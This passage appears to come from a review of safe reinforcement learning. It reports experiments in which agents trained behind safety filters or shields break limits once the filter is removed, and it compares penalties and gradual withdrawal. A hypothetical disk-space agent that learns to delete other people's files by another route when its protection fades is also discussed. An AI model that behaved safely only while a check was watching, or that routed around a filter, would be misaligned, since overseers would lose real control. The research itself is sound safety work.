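| Penalty alone | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Filter alone | 0.92 | 0.34 | 148 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 152 |
| Filter and penalty for triggering it | 0.73 | 0.46 | 148 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1 |

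In two dimensions, agents trained with a filter but no penalty docked almost every time with the filter on and about a third of the time with it off. With it off, they also broke the speed rules as often as agents trained with no protection, so training with the filter had not made the agents themselves any safer. Agents trained with only the penalty behaved much the same with the filter on or off. Agents trained with both the filter and a penalty for triggering it still depended on the filter in two dimensions but not in three.

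Hamilton and colleagues report spreads of 0.27, 0.47, 0.44 and 0.50 around the average docking rates of 0.92, 0.34, 0.73 and 0.46, respectively. Any yes-or-no outcomes with these averages would have the same spreads, so the spreads don't show how much the ten agents differed from one another. In the worst case, each agent either always docks or never does, and the standard error of each rate with the filter off is about 0.15. The fall from 0.92 to 0.34 is much too large to be luck. The fall from 0.73 to 0.46 could be partly luck, although the 148 steps in violation leave little doubt that these agents had not learned the speed limit. The researchers stress that some seeds produced dependent agents and others did not.

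Docking rates can also hide the problem by making the filter look unnecessary. With another filter, which used safety rules worked out in advance, agents trained without a penalty docked in 85% of two-dimensional episodes with the filter and 83% without it. But without it, the craft broke the speed rules in 155 of the 230 steps in an average episode.

The study tested four filter designs in each of the two docking tasks. With the filter off, PPO agents that had trained with a filter but no penalty for triggering it averaged between 90 and 155 steps in violation in all eight combinations of filter and task. Agents trained on the penalty alone averaged about one. Agents trained with both a filter and a penalty for triggering it averaged between one and six in four of the combinations and between 78 and 156 in the other four.

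One likely reason for these failures is the tiny penalty for triggering the filter. An agent lost 0.001 for each step on which it did so, while the penalty-only agents lost at least 0.1 for each step over the speed limit, and a successful docking earned 1. In the two-dimensional test in the table, the agents triggered the filter 108 times per episode and lost a total of 0.11. The comparison therefore favours the penalty on violations, and Hamilton and colleagues leave the effect of the penalty's size to later work.

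In a simpler task, balancing a pendulum, PPO agents trained with a filter on their actions kept it upright just as well after the filter was removed. The task reward already favored staying upright, so a good policy did not need the filter. The exception was when the software recorded the filter's action in place of the agent's own. In that case, the pendulum fell after an average of 65 steps out of 200 once the filter was off. Which action to record depends on the learning method. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends estimating the value of the action that was carried out, since that action produced the outcome. But on-policy methods such as PPO learn from actions chosen by the current policy, so the software has to record the action the agent proposed.

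Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a penalty alone produces the best agents, but they recommend combining a filter with a penalty when training itself has to be safe. The agents trained with only a penalty learned the speed limit by breaking it, which is harmless in a simulator but would be dangerous in orbit.

### How large a penalty for triggering the filter?

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) varied the penalty that the docking experiments had held fixed. They trained a simulated quadrotor to fly a figure of eight slightly larger than the space it was allowed to use, so following the path exactly meant breaking the limits. The reward measured how closely the drone kept to the path, with a maximum of 250 per flight. When the agent trained with the safety filter, each correction by the filter reduced its reward by the squared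 size of the correction multiplied by a penalty weight. They trained five agents at each weight and tested them from 100 starting points.

| Weight on corrections | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

A designer who tuned the weight for the best score with the filter on would choose 1, but the resulting drone could barely follow the path with the filter off. Raising the weight to 10 removed most of this dependence on the filter and lowered the score by less than 2%. Even at 10, scores without the filter had a spread of 50, so some flights scored far below the average.

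The score measures only tracking and does not reflect safety. With the filter off, every version of the agent broke the limits, though less often when the penalty was larger. The same was true of agents trained without the filter but with a penalty for each violation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise against removing the filter. During training, the filter cut the share of steps in which agents broke the limits from 67–83% to about 0.2%.

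A large penalty doesn't always keep an agent from depending on an outside enforcer. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a player can win by making the other snake crash. A shield blocked moves that carried too high a risk of collision within about 15 steps. Some agents lost 100 points for every blocked move, the same penalty as for losing a game. Each agent then played 1,000 games with the shield off. The agent trained without a shield won 870, and the one trained behind a shield without the extra penalty won 698. Of the two agents trained with the extra penalty, the one behind a strict shield won 776 and the one behind a permissive shield won 741. With a shield on, all four won between 906 and 925.

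Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty came too early for the agent to learn much from it. It fell on moves that might lead to a crash several steps later, so the agent never experienced the crash itself. By contrast, the agent without a shield had crashed many times and lost 100 points each time. The researchers do not report how much results varied between training runs, so the gap between 776 and 741 may be due to chance, but the penalty recovered less than half of the wins lost by training behind a shield.

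The same problem could affect the disk-space agent. A filter might stop it from loosening a folder's permissions because other people's files could later be lost. The agent then receives a penalty with no visible connection to any lost file, so it may learn to leave permissions alone but still delete the files by another route.

### Withdrawing a filter gradually

Designers may want to remove a filter because it is slow or blocks many harmless actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of removing one, which it calls a shield, in six small grid worlds where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Agents first trained with the shield for 1,000 episodes. As training continued, the researchers either switched the shield off for good or applied it at random, with a probability that fell gradually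 from 1 to 0. The table gives the number of violations, averaged over the six worlds, in a training run of 5,000 episodes and in tests afterwards.

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never used | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Withdrawn gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Kept on | 0 | 0 |

Some of the difference during training arises because a shield that works half the time still prevents violations. That can't explain the difference afterwards, when neither agent had a shield. An agent that suddenly loses its shield has many untested moves in its policy and has to learn all at once which of them are dangerous. If the shield is withdrawn gradually, the agent meets a few bad outcomes at a time and can correct its policy while the shield still catches most of its mistakes.

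Gradually withdrawing a shield works only if the bad outcomes lower the agent's reward. In several of these worlds, the agent lost 1,000 points for a collision or a trap, so a harm term replaced the shield as it faded. With only its task reward, the disk-space agent would learn to cause harm as its protection was withdrawn. Suppose a filter blocks the fast route with probability p and runs nothing in its place. Proposing the fast route then earns 10(1 − p) on average, which exceeds the careful route's 7 once p falls below 0.3. From then on, training pushes the agent towards destroying files, and withdrawing the filter more slowly only delays this. If the objective also subtracts 15 for the harm, proposing the fast route earns −5(1 − p) on average, which is below 7 whatever the value of p.

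### Training the policy to do without the filter

These experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and use small networks in games and simulated machines. Much of the newer work on filters never removes them, so it doesn't show how the agents behave without them. Oh and colleagues' theorem assumes a permanent filter, and their agents train without any information about it. Wu and colleagues train game-playing robots that learn tactics to avoid needless corrections, and they describe using the same filter in training and deployment as critical to their method. An agent like this can perform very well with the filter and still be unsafe without it.

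Others use the filter only during training. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, trained a network to drive a simulated racing car by copying an expert program, which broke the limits in about a quarter of its own test runs. Training alternated between two kinds of step. One moved the network's actions closer to the expert's. The other passed the network's own actions through a safety filter and trained it to output the nearest action the filter would accept. The finished network drove without the filter.

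Plain imitation broke the limits in 15.3% of test runs. Adding a penalty for unsafe actions to the imitation objective reduced this to 5.8% at the best of five weights, and the alternating method reduced it to 1.0%, with lap times within a hundredth of a second of each other. Four of the six networks trained with the alternating method at this setting had no violations in 120 runs each. With the penalty method, raising the weight to 10 increased violations to 20.7% of runs and made the driving slower.

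Here, training uses the corrections to change the network directly, so that it produces the safe action itself. In the arrangement that failed with the pendulum, the software instead treated the filter's action as if the agent had chosen it.

Much of the improvement came from the situations the network encountered during training. The car followed a mixture of the network's and the expert's driving, and the expert's actions in the places it reached became new examples. A safer network took the car to different places, which produced different examples. When Cao and Borrelli trained new networks by plain imitation on the examples from one of the safer runs, 3.6% of test runs broke the limits, compared with 30.6% when the examples came from a plain run.

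That is good evidence that a policy can retain what it learned from a filter, although it comes from one track and one kind of car. Cao and Borrelli's mathematical guarantee covers only the states in the training data, under conditions that the racing task does not meet. They still consider a filter at run time a sensible fallback.

### When several agents learn under incentives

When incentives are removed from a group, each agent's best choice also depends on what the others do. Suppose two agents clean the same disk, and each can label its files so that the other knows what to keep. If both label, each earns 8. If neither does, each earns 6. If only one does, it earns 5 and the other earns 7. An agent whose partner doesn't label loses 1 by starting, so the pair can stay at 6. If an authority imposes an expected fine above 1 for leaving files unlabelled, both agents start labelling. After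 the authority withdraws the fine, an agent that stops while the other keeps labelling drops from 8 to 7, so both have a reason to continue.

In the Escape Room game described earlier, by contrast, the agent at the lever loses 1 point each time it pulls, whatever the other agent does, and only the payments from the tax make pulling worthwhile. Once the payments stop, further training would teach it to leave the lever alone. If its weights no longer change, it keeps pulling at a loss, just as an agent with fixed weights keeps to the careful route after its harm term is removed. Cooperation should therefore outlast the incentives if each agent scores higher by cooperating when the others do, or if nobody trains the agents any further.

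A direct test would switch off the incentives after the agents have learned with them, then let the agents keep learning. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, studied a related weakness in groups whose members learn to reward one another. They found that cooperation rose and collapsed at regular intervals during learning, even though the agents could still reward one another.

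Dong and colleagues attribute this mainly to a second-order social dilemma, in which each agent would rather leave it to the others to provide the incentives. If an agent gives up 1 to reward another, and the resulting cooperation is worth 0.5 to each of five agents including the giver, the group gains 2.5 but the giver recovers only half of what it gave up. Each agent therefore does better by leaving the rewards to the others. When they all do this, the enforcement disappears without anyone having removed it, and defection returns. The researchers made cooperation stable by building in homophily, the human tendency to favour those who are similar. Cooperation held both when agents contributed to a public good and when they could overuse a shared resource.
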